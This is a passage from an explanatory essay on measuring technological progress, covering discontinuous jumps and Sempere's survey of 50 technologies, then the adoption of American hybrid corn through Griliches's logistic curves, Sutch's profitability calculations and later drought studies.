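The best way to avoid both tricks is to use a metric that many people were already trying to improve. Competitors will have taken the easy gains as they appeared, so a sudden large gain is informative. For example, the amount of petroleum people burn could leap because they switched from another fuel, while the cost of heating a house hardly changed. Households were trying to stay warm cheaply, so the cost of heating is the better test. Historians can also justify this choice of metric regardless of how the graph turns out.

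Large jumps can happen even in a metric that people compete hard to improve. Shipping lines competed for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the fastest regular liner held a title, the Blue Riband. Aeroplanes were nevertheless 351 years ahead of the trend, because competition among ships had not used up the gains available to a different kind of machine. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer in metrics that people work harder to improve. The Great Eastern also shows that two people can agree on the metric and still disagree about the trend curve.

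Secrecy also makes jumps hard to measure because, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out, progress can be gradual inside an organisation and abrupt to everyone else. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the public saw a sudden leap, but the company had watched the program improve step by step. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a claim about a jump should specify whose records it uses.

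### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

Sempere later tried to estimate how common jumps are without starting from likely cases. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had been abrupt. He concluded that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24 percent of the list.

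He then assumed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for large, robust ones. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10. To estimate timing, he measured how long each technology took to have its first big jump, counting from its beginning or from 1750, whichever was later. Leaving out printing, the average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 percent a year for a technology that has a jump. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 0.1 percent a year for any given technology.

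The list is a fairer sample than AI Impacts' because its compilers weren't looking for jumps, and it includes technologies that have no convenient numbers. But the results depend on one person's quick judgements, and Sempere suspected that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the technologies that he thought plausibly had big jumps, and found large, robust ones in three. This small overlap offers some support for his assumption of a third.

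For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30 percent, with a chance of perhaps 2 percent a year if a jump does happen. He said he had not reached these numbers in a principled way. They also refer to a jump at any point in the technology's history, so a jump just as AI reaches human-level ability is less likely.

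## Measuring adoption: how hybrid corn spread

A performance record shows what the best device can do, but not how many people use it. To measure use, historians and economists plot an *adoption curve*, the share of possible users or uses that have taken up a technology at each date. The best-known example is hybrid corn, which replaced older varieties on nearly all American corn land between the early 1930s and 1960. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated hybrid corn's share of the corn acreage in each state every year from 1933. By these estimates, the change took about ten years in Iowa and almost thirty in the country as a whole.

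### What hybrid corn is

Until the 1930s American farmers grew open-pollinated corn. The wind carried pollen from plant to plant, and farmers saved seed from their best ears to plant the next spring. Crow (1998) writes in *90 Years Ago* that this selection easily changed traits such as the plant's appearance but did little for yield.

To make a hybrid, a breeder first fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years. The resulting *inbred lines* are uniform but small and weak. When the breeder crosses two unrelated lines, the offspring are vigorous again, and some crosses yield more than the varieties the breeder started with. Geneticists call this effect hybrid vigour, or heterosis.

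Hybrid corn does not breed true, so a farmer who saves and replants its seed gets an uneven crop with a lower yield. Farmers therefore have to buy new seed each year. *Breeding confusion* (Curry, 2023) explains that this made hybrids very attractive to seed companies. It also makes acreage a good measure of use, because every hybrid field required a seed purchase that season, so farmers who tried hybrids and gave them up are not counted.

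### From the first crosses to seed in quantity

In January 1908 George Shull, a geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, reported that his inbred corn had deteriorated but that crosses between inbred lines recovered completely. Many outyielded the original varieties. Edward East, who was doing similar experiments in Connecticut, wrote to Shull the next month that he wondered why he had been "so stupid" as to miss it. But East doubted the method was useful, because the seed for a hybrid crop had to grow on a puny inbred parent, which produced so little that the seed would cost more than the extra corn was worth.

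Donald Jones, a young breeder at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved this problem with the *double cross*. He started with four inbred lines instead of two, crossed them in pairs, and then crossed the two resulting hybrids. The seed for sale now grew on vigorous hybrid plants, so there was plenty of it. Jones published the idea in 1918, although Mangelsdorf's *Donald Forsha Jones* dates the invention to 1917.

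The next demonstration took place in public, at the Iowa corn yield test, which from 1920 compared farmers' and breeders' seed under similar growing conditions. Henry A. Wallace, a magazine editor who later became Secretary of Agriculture, entered hybrids that at first failed to beat the best open-pollinated corn. His Copper Cross won in 1924, the first hybrid to do so according to *The Cornbelt's Last Open Pollinated Corn* (Curry, 2023). Hybrid entries rose from one in 1923 to 206 in 1927.

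Crow dates the first commercial sale to 1924, when Wallace sold a few bushels. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, dates it to 1925, and some seed had already been sold in Connecticut in 1920. None of these sales made hybrids available to most farmers. Wallace wrote in March 1925 that the revolution had not come yet but would within 10 or 15 years, and he was right.

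In 1926 he founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed, later called Pioneer Hi-Bred. Pioneer had no hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. Public experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana first supplied hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. DeKalb, another large producer, had its first substantial crop of seed, 14,500 bushels, in 1935.

Hybrids passed a tenth of Iowa's corn acreage in about 1936. That was 28 years after the crosses of 1908, 18 years after the double cross, 12 years after the yield-test win and three years after the stations' first commercial quantities.

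### Griliches's curve

The standard way to summarise an adoption curve comes from the economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a doctoral thesis that he also published as a journal article. He noticed that hybrid corn's share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again in almost every area. He described this S-shape with the *logistic curve*:

*P* = *K* ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*a* + *bt*)</sup>)

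Here *P* is the percentage of corn acreage under hybrids in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling that percentage eventually reaches, *b* is the slope, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Griliches counted *t* from 1940. The share grows at a rate of *bP*(*K* − *P*) ÷ *K* a year. Growth is slow at the start because few farmers have switched, slow at the end because few are left to switch, and fastest halfway to the ceiling.

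Dividing *P* by the distance still to go and taking the natural logarithm turns the S into a straight line:

ln(*P* ÷ (*K* − *P*)) = *a* + *bt*

An ordinary least-squares fit then gives *a* and *b*, provided the ceiling *K* is known. Griliches estimated *K* by eye, plotting each area's figures on logistic graph paper and trying different ceilings until the points fell roughly on a line. He dropped observations below 5 percent or above 95 percent of the ceiling, where a small error in the share becomes a large error on the transformed scale.

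The curve never quite touches zero, so it has no natural starting point. Griliches defined the *origin* as the date at which an area reached 10 percent of its ceiling, as a sign that good hybrids had passed the experimental stage and were on sale in quantity. Since ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) is about −2.2, the origin is

*t* = (−2.2 − *a*) ÷ *b*

For Iowa, with a ceiling of 100 percent, this is the date when hybrids covered 10 percent of all corn land. For Louisiana, where he put the ceiling at 53 percent, it is the date when they covered only 5.3 percent.

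He fitted the curve to 31 states, which grew almost all the country's corn, and to 132 of the 249 crop reporting districts within them. (The USDA usually divided a state into nine such districts.) This reduced thousands of figures to an origin, a slope and a ceiling for each place.

### What a slope means in years

Suppose an area goes from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling. On the straight-line scale it starts at ln(12 ÷ 88), or −1.99, and finishes at ln(88 ÷ 12), or +1.99. The distance is 3.98, and the slope is the distance covered each year, so

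years from 12% to 88% = 3.98 ÷ *b*

At a slope of 1.00, adoption therefore takes about four years to rise from 12 to 88 percent, with yearly shares of 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent. At a slope of 0.5, the same rise takes about eight years, with yearly shares of 12, 18, 27, 38, 50, 62, 73, 82 and 88 percent.

Iowa's figures provide a check on the method. The state's origin was 4.34 years before 1940 and its slope was 1.02, so *a* is −2.2 + 1.02 × 4.34, or 2.23. The curve gives a share of about 5 percent for 1935, when *t* is −5, and about 90 percent for 1940. The recorded shares were 6 and 90 percent.

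The last column of this table applies the same arithmetic to a selection of Griliches's state results.

| State | Origin | Slope | Ceiling | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1935.5 | 0.79 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 100% | 3.9 |
| Wisconsin | 1936.5 | 0.69 | 91% | 5.8 |
| Pennsylvania | 1938.7 | 0.48 | 95% | 8.3 |
| Kansas | 1940.4 | 0.45 | 94% | 8.9 |
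| Tennessee | 1942.7 | 0.34 | 80% | 11.7 |
| Texas | 1943.6 | 0.55 | 78% | 7.2 |
| Louisiana | 1944.9 | 0.45 | 53% | 8.9 |
| Georgia | 1947.9 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.0 |

The decimals make the origins look more precise than they are. Sutch applies the same 10 percent rule but dates Iowa's start to 1936 and Illinois's to 1937, which reverses their order in the table.

The curves fit very closely, with an *r*² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.89 or more in every state. Griliches advised caution about these values, because they describe the transformed figures and leave out the extremes. Some of the smoothness may also come from the statisticians who prepared the data. The USDA based its estimates on questionnaires that about 70 percent of farmers did not return, and it told its state statisticians, "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." But Griliches read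 their correspondence and concluded that they had relied mainly on the farmers' answers. The figures also vary a good deal from year to year, which heavy smoothing would have prevented.

The ceilings are the least reliable of the three numbers, because adoption was still far from complete in many southern states when Griliches estimated them. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he expected the South to level off at 70 to 80 percent, well above the 53 percent he had fitted for Louisiana and the 60 percent for Mississippi and South Carolina. An error in the ceiling also affects the origin. On the same fitted curve, raising Louisiana's ceiling to 80 percent would move its origin about a year later.

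### Fast states, slow nation

Hybrids went from 0.7 percent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933 to 99.5 percent in 1943, according to Sutch. Nationally, they went from 0.1 percent in 1933 to 96.3 percent in 1960, which took 27 years instead of ten. People usually compare the national figures with a narrower range for Iowa, from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. That exaggerates the difference, because the narrower range leaves out the slow beginning and end of Iowa's curve.

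The main reason for the difference is that the states started at different times. In 1942 the USDA announced that the heart of the Corn Belt had adopted hybrid seed on nearly 100 percent of its acreage. Georgia's origin was still almost six years away. According to Marketplace (2013), hybrid corn's national share reached 50 percent by 1943 and passed 90 percent only by 1956.

Fast local changes can add up to a slow national one. A hypothetical country has four equal regions, each starting four years after the one before, with a slope of 1.00 and a ceiling of 100 percent. Adoption rises from 12 to 88 percent in four years in each region, but takes just over twelve years to do so nationally. A region gains 23 percentage points in the year after its midpoint, while the country never gains much more than six in a year. The national curve is almost straight for most of its length. As Griliches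 pointed out, the sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, although it comes close if the parts are similar enough.

The same thing happens within a state. The central district of Illinois had its origin in 1935 and a slope of 1.17, so it went from 12 to 88 percent in only 3.4 years. The two southern corners of the state started about four years later and adopted more slowly. Illinois as a whole has a slope of 0.79 and took five years to cover the same range, which understates the speed of adoption in the centre and overstates it in the far south-west.

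Even a district's curve averages together farmers who each switched gradually. Hardly any Iowa farmers planted only hybrid corn the first time they tried it. Pioneer encouraged small trials by giving away eight-pound bags of seed, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026). The company also offered to plant half a field with its hybrid and charge the farmer only if that half did better.

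Staggered adoption also smooths the performance record. Crow reports that American corn yields hardly rose before the 1930s, then gained about one bushel an acre each year while farmers used double crosses, and almost two after improved single crosses replaced them from the 1960s. By the definitions used for performance jumps, this is a change of rate. A farmer who switched could see a step up in one season, but the national average still included the fields of farmers who had not. More fertiliser, denser planting and better machinery also contributed to the rise. Crow cites an experiment that grew hybrids dating from 1930 to 1970 under the same conditions, in which genetics accounted for at least 60 percent of the improvement.

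### Availability and acceptance

Farmers could start late because they were reluctant, which Griliches called an *acceptance* problem, or because they had nothing suitable to buy, which he called an *availability* problem. The distinction is essential for hybrid corn, which he described as "an invention of a method of inventing". Jones's double cross gave breeders a way to make good seed, but they still had to breed hybrids for each region's climate, pests and growing season. Iowa's hybrids would not have done as well in Georgia. Much of the South had no satisfactory hybrids until the mid-1940s, so it makes little sense to call its farmers slow before then.

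Griliches treated the origin, the date of 10 percent adoption, as a measure of availability and the slope as a measure of acceptance. Dating availability this way is risky because farmers have to accept a seed before it can cover a tenth of the land. He therefore checked official yield tests for the first year in which hybrids clearly beat open-pollinated corn in each area. The two sets of dates put the areas in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, which supports using the origin to rank areas. But the origin came about two years after the yield-test date on average, so it is a late estimate of when good seed first existed.

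Separating the slope from supply also requires assuming that seed was not scarce once adoption was under way. Griliches found only local and temporary shortages after the first few years.

### Seed firms and the start dates

Griliches argued that seed companies first bred and sold hybrids where they expected the most profit, which depended on the size of the market, the cost of selling there and the cost of developing a suitable hybrid. Selling costs differed greatly between regions. In the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, salesmen sold almost 90 percent of the seed by visiting individual farms. This would have been far too expensive in the South, where each farm grew little corn, so farmers there bought seed from shops.

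He measured the market mainly by *market density*, the corn acreage likely to end up under hybrids divided by all the farmland in the area. If the argument is right, denser markets should have earlier origins, so density and date of origin should be negatively correlated.

| Areas compared | Correlation between origin and market density |
|---|---|
| 31 states | −0.44 |
| 132 crop reporting districts | −0.55 |
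| 12 regions suited to similar hybrids | −0.69 |
| 16 groups of districts, by starting year | −0.82 |
| The same groups without the Southeast | −0.94 |

Griliches preferred the grouped results because seed companies did not plan their sales around state or district boundaries. But averaging many districts removes most of their individual variation, so the highest figures are weak evidence of how well density predicted the date for any one district.

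Density was also hard to separate from distance, because it declined fairly steadily away from the Corn Belt. Hybrids might have spread from each area to the next. When Griliches controlled for the earliest origin date among an area's neighbours, the correlation with density shrank to −0.24 for states and −0.08 for districts, though it was −0.90 for areas grouped by starting year.

Other evidence supports the profit account. The inventors worked in New York and Connecticut, yet large-scale sales began in the Midwest, where the market was. South-eastern Pennsylvania, which grew corn more densely than its neighbours, reached its origin before any of them. Executives of the major seed companies also told Griliches that market size was one of the main things they considered.

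Public research also affected the dates. Hybrids spread faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have similar growing seasons and could often use the same hybrid. They spread north sooner than south partly because stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin had started breeding early. The south-eastern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s, and some areas used state police powers to keep outside seed companies away.

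### Farmers and the slopes

Griliches expected that once good seed was on sale, farmers would switch faster where they had more to gain. A bigger gain is a stronger incentive and is easier to notice after a season or two of trials. The profit per acre from switching is the extra yield multiplied by the price of corn, minus the extra cost of the seed. He left out prices because they varied little between areas.

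To estimate the extra yield, he used the average yield before hybrids arrived. Breeders generally believed that hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than open-pollinated corn everywhere. A 20 percent gain adds eight bushels an acre on land that used to yield 40, but only four on land that yielded 20. He also used the average corn acreage per farm, because a farmer with more corn gains more in total from the same increase per acre.

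Areas with different ceilings can have the same slope and still gain different numbers of percentage points a year, so he multiplied each slope by its ceiling. For the 31 states, the regression was

*bK* = constant + 0.006 × (corn acres per farm) + 0.017 × (earlier yield in bushels per acre)

The standard errors were 0.002 and 0.005, so both effects are unlikely to be due to chance. The adjusted slope was 0.17 higher for each extra ten bushels of earlier yield and 0.06 higher for each extra ten acres of corn per farm. Together the two measures accounted for 66 percent of the variation between states. Four similar regressions on the 132 districts, two of which used farmers' own reports of the yield difference, accounted for 57 to 69 percent. The same measures of profitability accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in states' ceilings, which fits the idea that hybrids were not profitable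 for every farmer in poor corn areas.

These results are stronger than those for the start dates, but they don't rule out other explanations. An index of farmers' living standards added nothing significant to the state regressions. Yet poor farmers and poor corn land were usually found together, so Griliches admitted it was difficult to tell which had slowed adoption. The dry western edge of the Corn Belt was an exception, because farmers there were not especially poor but still adopted hybrids slowly.

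The regressions compare places and do not explain the timing within a place. Along a logistic curve, an area's adoption changes only with time, and Griliches (1998) wrote in his *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* that he had not been entirely happy with this. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried to predict each year's hybrid share in Kansas from profits in the previous year or two. A simple time trend accounted for about 90 percent of the variation, and recent profits added only 1 to 4 percentage points. He concluded that he had chosen a poor measure of the profits farmers expected. Sutch, however, disputes that hybrids had any clear economic advantage when farmers planted their corn in 1936.

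## Testing whether profit set the pace of hybrid corn

Profit could explain why hybrid corn spread faster in some states than in others, even if the first farmers to plant it made no profit. In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, Sutch (2008) cites field trials in Iowa as grounds for doubting that those farmers profited.

### The yield advantage in Iowa's trials

Griliches's figure of 15 to 20 percent more corn came from sources dated 1940 to 1952. None dealt with 1932 to 1936, when the first Iowa farmers switched. One was an estimate by the agronomist G. F. Sprague, who compared Iowa's yields in 1933 and 1943 and credited the whole increase to hybrid seed.

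Sutch turned to the Iowa corn yield test instead, in which a volunteer farmer in each of 12 districts grew several varieties in adjacent fields. Hybrids fell behind in only two of 166 district results from 1926 to 1940. But their average lead from 1926 to 1933 was 9.3 percent, and in District 6 in eastern Iowa, where farmers first took up hybrids in large numbers, it was only 7 percent.

Griliches knew about trials like these but did not use them because the fields were unlike ordinary farms. Iowa's trials yielded around 80 bushels an acre when the state average was about 40, and North Carolina's yielded more than 100 when the state average was about 30. Sutch replies that Griliches's theory requires only the percentage advantage. If the trial fields were unusually good, they would also exaggerate the bushels a farmer could gain and make hybrids look more profitable.

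The trial averages may still understate the yield lead a careful buyer could get, because they cover all the hybrids tested and a farmer needed only one good one. Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, also point out that Sutch's figures leave out varieties that were not grown in every district of a section of the state. Including them raises the hybrids' average lead for 1928 to 1932 from 9.5 to 10.7 percent.

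The lower figure barely affects Griliches's comparison between states. He assumed the same percentage gain everywhere, so replacing 20 percent with 9 shrinks every state's gain in proportion and leaves the correlations unchanged. The lower figure matters much more to whether hybrids were profitable at all, because the seed cost roughly the same per acre on good land and bad.

### Sutch's break-even sum

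To recover the cost of the seed, a farmer needed an extra yield per acre of

price of a bushel of seed ÷ (acres it plants × price of a bushel of corn)

Hybrid seed sold for about $6 a bushel in Iowa during the Depression. Sutch assumed that a bushel of seed was enough for two acres, which makes the cost $3 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so the farmer needed 3 ÷ 0.32, or about 9.4, extra bushels an acre to cover the cost of the seed.

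The average Iowa farm produced 38.2 bushels an acre, so a 9.3 percent gain from hybrids would have added 3.6 bushels. The experienced farmers who ran the trials got 61.3 bushels from open-pollinated corn, so they could expect 5.7 more from hybrids. At 32 cents a bushel, the average farmer would have lost about $1.86 an acre by planting hybrids, and the trial farmer about $1.18.

In the late 1920s corn had sold for 80 to 85 cents. At 80 cents, the break-even point drops to 3.75 bushels. With the same seed, the trial farmer now makes $1.56 an acre and the average farmer loses only 16 cents.

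Sutch revised the calculation in his 2011 version after a former Pioneer employee explained that Corn Belt farmers in the 1930s planted three acres with a bushel of seed.

| Acres planted per bushel of seed | Seed cost per acre | Break-even with corn at 32 cents | Break-even with corn at 80 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (2008 version) | $3 | 9.4 bushels | 3.75 bushels |
| Three (2011 version) | $2 | 6.25 bushels | 2.5 bushels |

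The correction shrinks the trial farmer's loss at 32 cents from $1.18 an acre to 18 cents, and at 80 cents even the average farmer makes a profit. Sutch still concludes that hybrids did not pay, but the corrected figures put good farmers close to breaking even. He also uses the corn price of 1931 and 1932, which is a few years old for his claim that hybrids had no clear advantage as late as the spring of 1936.

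The sum also treats the old seed as free. That is nearly right for a farmer who saved his own, but some farmers bought open-pollinated seed. In the late 1930s hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much, according to Meyers and Rhode. If the same ratio held earlier, a farmer who already bought seed paid about $1.43 an acre extra for hybrids. At 32 cents a bushel, he needed 4.5 more bushels an acre to cover that, which a trial farmer could expect.

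Meyers and Rhode also object that Sutch took the seed price as given and left out the sellers' subsidies. Pioneer's average price fell by almost half, from $10.43 a bushel for the 1930 crop to $5.41 for 1933. Under its half-field offer, the farmer gave Pioneer only half of any extra corn, so he could hardly lose on the seed. Sutch himself describes this offer and says it moved the costs and risks to the company. For farmers who accepted it, planting hybrids made sense even when the full price was too high.

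Griliches's own estimate of profitability was far more favourable. He calculated that Kansas farmers earned 300 to 1,000 percent on the extra cost of hybrid seed. But his Kansas figures start in 1940, when farmers could buy better hybrids, so they are weak evidence about the choice an Iowa farmer faced in 1932.

### Promotion and drought

Sutch thinks the early adopters chose hybrids because of promotion, and many later ones because of drought. The chief promoter was Wallace, who praised hybrids in his magazine, *Wallaces' Farmer*, and kept his financial interest in Pioneer after becoming Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. He devoted the USDA's 1936 yearbook entirely to plant and animal breeding, and members of Congress distributed it widely to farmers. One headline promised yield gains of "up to 35 percent", even though the article relied on the same Iowa trials.

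Severe droughts struck in 1934 and 1936, and in both years Iowa's farmers left 30 to 40 percent of their planted corn unharvested. In the 1936 trials, the hybrids' yield advantage ranged from 7 percent in one district to 54 percent in another. The president of a seed company later recalled that in many parts of Iowa hybrids had yielded about twice as much as other corn on the same farm.

In 1937 hybrids' share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points. Pioneer sold 40,586 bushels of seed for that year's crop, up from 16,525 in 1933, even though its average price rose from $6.58 to $9.96. Seed companies spent much of their new profits on research, and the hybrids improved. The hybrids' average lead in the Iowa trials reached 16 percent in 1937 to 1939, so by then Griliches's figure was about right.

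Sutch tested whether the drought sped up the adoption of hybrid corn in 44 Corn Belt districts. He measured how far each district's 1936 yield fell below normal and estimated when hybrids reached 40 percent of its corn acreage. Districts with larger shortfalls reached that level slightly sooner. His coefficients imply that a 40 percent fall in yield made the date about seven months earlier, while a normal yield ten bushels higher made it about two and a half years earlier. Since normal yield is one of Griliches's measures of profitability, this regression supports profit as an explanation at least as strongly as drought.

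Sutch's analysis may also understate the effect of the drought. He could not find the original district figures, so he worked from Griliches's fitted curves, which would smooth out any sudden rush to buy seed.

District 6 is a problem for both explanations. Hybrids passed 10 percent of its corn acreage in 1935, and Sutch estimates that they reached 40 percent in 1936. Farmers chose their seed for 1936 before that summer's drought. They had not seen much drought resistance in 1934 either, when hybrids led by only 6 percent in the district's trial. Promotion and free trials may explain the early start. Hybrids also stood up better in the field and resisted disease, and yield comparisons may not capture the full value of these traits to farmers.

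### Meyers and Rhode's test of the drought account

In a 2020 working paper, Meyers and Rhode tested the drought account with the records Sutch could not find. Griliches's papers at Harvard contained the district adoption figures, some on graphs he had drawn by hand, and unpublished comparisons of hybrid and open-pollinated yields in many states.

Heat above 29°C tends to reduce corn yields, so Meyers and Rhode measured heat mainly in *extreme degree-days*, the number of degrees by which a day's average temperature exceeds that level. A day averaging 31°C counts as two. They added up the degree-days from April to September and compared hot and mild seasons within each district, allowing for rainfall and changes over time.

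In the Iowa trials, 100 more extreme degree-days raised hybrids' percentage yield advantage over open-pollinated corn by 22 or 42 points, depending on which of two methods was used to allow for changes over time. An average Iowa season had 57 extreme degree-days, so 100 more is a very hot summer. This result fits Sutch's account.

The wider data do not show that hybrids were especially resistant to drought. Across the districts with records for 1937 to 1941, extreme heat made no statistically significant difference to the gap in bushels between hybrid and open-pollinated corn. Another set of figures, for 1939 to 1953, compares the two on the same farms. In those figures, 100 more extreme degree-days shrank the gap by 30 percent under one of two methods, and the other method gave no clear result. Meyers and Rhode conclude that hybrids raised yields in many kinds of weather and that their special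 resistance to drought was particular to Iowa.

Part of this contrast may come from the choice of measure, because the Iowa test uses a ratio and the wider tests use a difference in bushels. In the 1937 to 1941 data, hybrids averaged 51 bushels an acre and open-pollinated corn 41. Applying the estimated effects of 100 more extreme degree-days cuts these yields to about 25 and 14. The gap hardly changes, at about 11 bushels, but the hybrids' lead rises from 26 percent to 82 percent. A farmer who saw a neighbor's hybrids in such a year would have been very impressed, but his profit from switching depended on the difference in bushels, so it would have grown only if the drought also raised the price of corn.

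Another limit is that the yield comparisons outside Iowa begin in 1937, so they can't show how hybrids performed there during the drought that is supposed to have persuaded farmers to buy them. By 1937 seed companies were also introducing many new varieties.

In *Discussion of "Causes of Hybrid Corn Adoption from 1933 to 1955"*, the economist Michael Roberts accepts that drought hastened the first wave of adoption, but finds it hard to see how hybrids would not have caught on anyway, "if only a year or two later". He also asks whether the hybrids' advantage in drought was large enough to justify buying them. One dry summer does not normally make the next more likely, so farmers would have needed to believe that the climate had worsened. After several of the hottest and driest years on record, they may well have believed this, but nobody has yet calculated how strong that belief had to be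 to justify the purchase.

Some of his comments are about a first draft, in which Meyers and Rhode predicted adoption from the previous season's weather. The published paper tests yields instead. It can show whether hybrids had an advantage in hot weather, but not how many farmers switched because of that advantage.

### Neighbours and social influence

Sociologists had studied farmers' switch to hybrid corn before Griliches did. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published the best-known survey in 1943. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Gross's task was to interview 300 farmers in the Iowa communities of Scranton and Grand Junction. Most had first heard of hybrid seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. Younger and better-educated farmers switched more readily. In their later, fuller report, *Acceptance and diffusion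 of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross found that some farmers had used hybrids for ten years or more before others did.

Farmers in the same community had much the same weather, prices and choice of seed, so regional differences in profit can't explain a ten-year gap between them. Differences between farms might, since farmers with more corn had more to gain and those with more cash had less to fear. The influence of neighbours is also hard to separate from profit, because a farmer who copied his neighbour may have been following fashion or may have seen how much corn the neighbour harvested. The interviews also relied on farmers' memories of decisions often made years earlier.

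Ryan and Gross called farmers who had not tried hybrids by 1937 or 1938 "conservative beyond all demands of reasonable business methods". If Sutch's calculation is roughly right, this criticism was unfair to those who had simply waited through the early 1930s.

The S-shaped curve does not settle whether profit set the pace, because imitation can produce it too. In a model by the economist Edwin Mansfield, adoption follows a logistic curve because a farmer becomes more likely to switch as more of his neighbours do. Griliches thought that social differences decided which individuals adopted first but tended to cancel out between regions. He added that with a little ingenuity he could redefine 90 percent of the "sociological" variables as economic ones.

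Meyers and Rhode report that in 1980 the economist Robert Dixon extended the state figures and found that adoption had continued past Griliches's ceilings, including the 53 percent ceiling for Louisiana, and had reached nearly 100 percent almost everywhere. Griliches published a short reply the same year. He had already acknowledged in his thesis that ceilings in the South might be moving, though he doubted that this would seriously bias his results.

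Dixon's finding is evidence against fixed ceilings, but not necessarily against the idea that profit set the pace. Hybrids kept improving, and the price of their seed fell from about 3.5 times that of open-pollinated seed in the late 1930s to 1.8 times in the mid-1950s. Hybrids could therefore have become worth buying by 1955 for farmers who had been right to refuse them in 1945. Extending the curves can't show whether farmers were responding to those changes or to their neighbours.

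In 2007, Jonathan Skinner and Douglas Staiger compared the adoption of hybrid corn with that of quite different technologies. They found that states quick to adopt hybrid corn also tended to be quick, decades later, to adopt beta blockers, cheap drugs that help heart-attack patients survive. The profit from growing corn can't explain what doctors prescribe, so the pattern suggests that some states were generally more open to new methods, perhaps because of education or social ties. We can't tell from this how much that openness mattered for corn, and good corn land may itself have made some states richer and better educated.

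### What a 700 percent return means

In 1958 Griliches estimated that, as of 1955, research on hybrid corn was earning a *social return* of at least 700 percent a year. A social return compares the benefits to everyone, including people who buy food, with what public and private researchers spent.

In an example from the USDA Economic Research Service, a dollar that yields 50 cents every year forever earns a 50 percent rate of return. Likewise, a 700 percent return means that each dollar of past research spending, with interest added up to 1955, was yielding seven dollars a year. It does not mean that the money grew eightfold every year.

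The figure also reflects little of the long wait before the benefits began. Suppose a dollar of research yields nothing for 20 years and then seven dollars every year. Its *internal rate of return*, the interest rate at which the benefits are worth what the research cost, is only about 20 percent. The internal rate became the standard measure in later studies of farm research. Griliches doubted its usefulness here and also reported the ratio of benefits to costs, according to *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*.

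Sutch's lower figure for the yield advantage should not change the estimate much, because farmers planted most of their hybrid corn after 1937, when the advantage was larger. The choice of what to compare hybrids with may matter more. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* argues that researchers in effect abandoned other ways of breeding corn once funding went to hybrids. If they could have improved open-pollinated corn for the same money, part of the gain would have come without hybrids. Hybrid corn was also an unusually successful project, so its return is a poor guide to research in general.

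### Dividing the gain among seed, fertiliser and machinery

Average American corn yields rose from about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 to 135 in 2000 to 2002. Hybrid seed cannot explain all of this increase. Sutch found that yields of wheat, cotton, potatoes, barley, tobacco and oats also began to rise sharply in the mid-1930s, although breeders had not developed successful commercial hybrids of any of them. The only common cause he could identify was cheap synthetic fertiliser.

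The gains can't simply be divided among the improvements, because the improvements depended on each other. Breeders developed hybrids that could absorb more nitrogen and stand closer together, but dense planting needed heavy fertiliser, and it needed tractors because a horse could not walk between narrow rows. Corn Belt farmers planted 9 percent of their corn with tractor planters in 1939 and 44 percent in 1946.

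If new seed alone adds 5 bushels an acre, fertiliser alone adds 5, and the two together add 20, then 10 of those 20 bushels come from using both. A historian who counts the seed's effect first will credit 5 bushels to the seed and 15 to the fertiliser, while one who counts the fertiliser's effect first will do the reverse.

Side-by-side trials like the one Crow cites avoid some of this difficulty. In another, researchers in central Iowa planted 41 Pioneer hybrids introduced between 1934 and 1989, and yields rose by 1.16 bushels an acre with each later year of introduction. This is good evidence that the seed improved. But the researchers grew all the varieties in 1989 and 1990, so the experiment can't show how much the newer seed would have raised yields on a 1930s farm with horses and little fertiliser.

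### Hybrid corn on the three measures

The first demonstration of hybrid corn can be dated anywhere from the crosses of 1908 to the yield-test win of 1924, depending on the criterion. Even the latest date is well before most farmers could benefit.

The performance jump was modest, at about 9 percent in the early trials and 16 percent by the late 1930s. The larger change was in how fast yields rose each year. The jump can't be meaningfully expressed as years of earlier progress, because national corn yields showed no clear trend before 1936 and the calculation would divide by a rate close to zero.

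The economic value of hybrid corn arrived quickly in Iowa, mostly in the five years or so after 1936, and gradually across the country as a whole. Profit explains much of the difference in adoption between regions once good hybrids were on sale. It explains the earliest Iowa adopters less well, since some of them may have switched only because a seed company took on the risk. The drought probably made most farmers who switched do so earlier, but by a year or two at most.

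## Measuring value across a whole economy

Hybrid corn had one use on one crop, so its value is the value of the extra bushels minus the cost of the seed. No single price or yield can measure the total value of steam engines or electric motors, which had hundreds of uses in different industries. Economists have five main ways to measure the value of such a technology.

### Five measures of value

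| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | The money buyers spend on the technology | Benefits beyond the price buyers pay |
| Share of users | The proportion of people, firms or land using it | How much each of them uses it |
| Intensity of use | The amount in use, relative to population or national income | What that use is worth |
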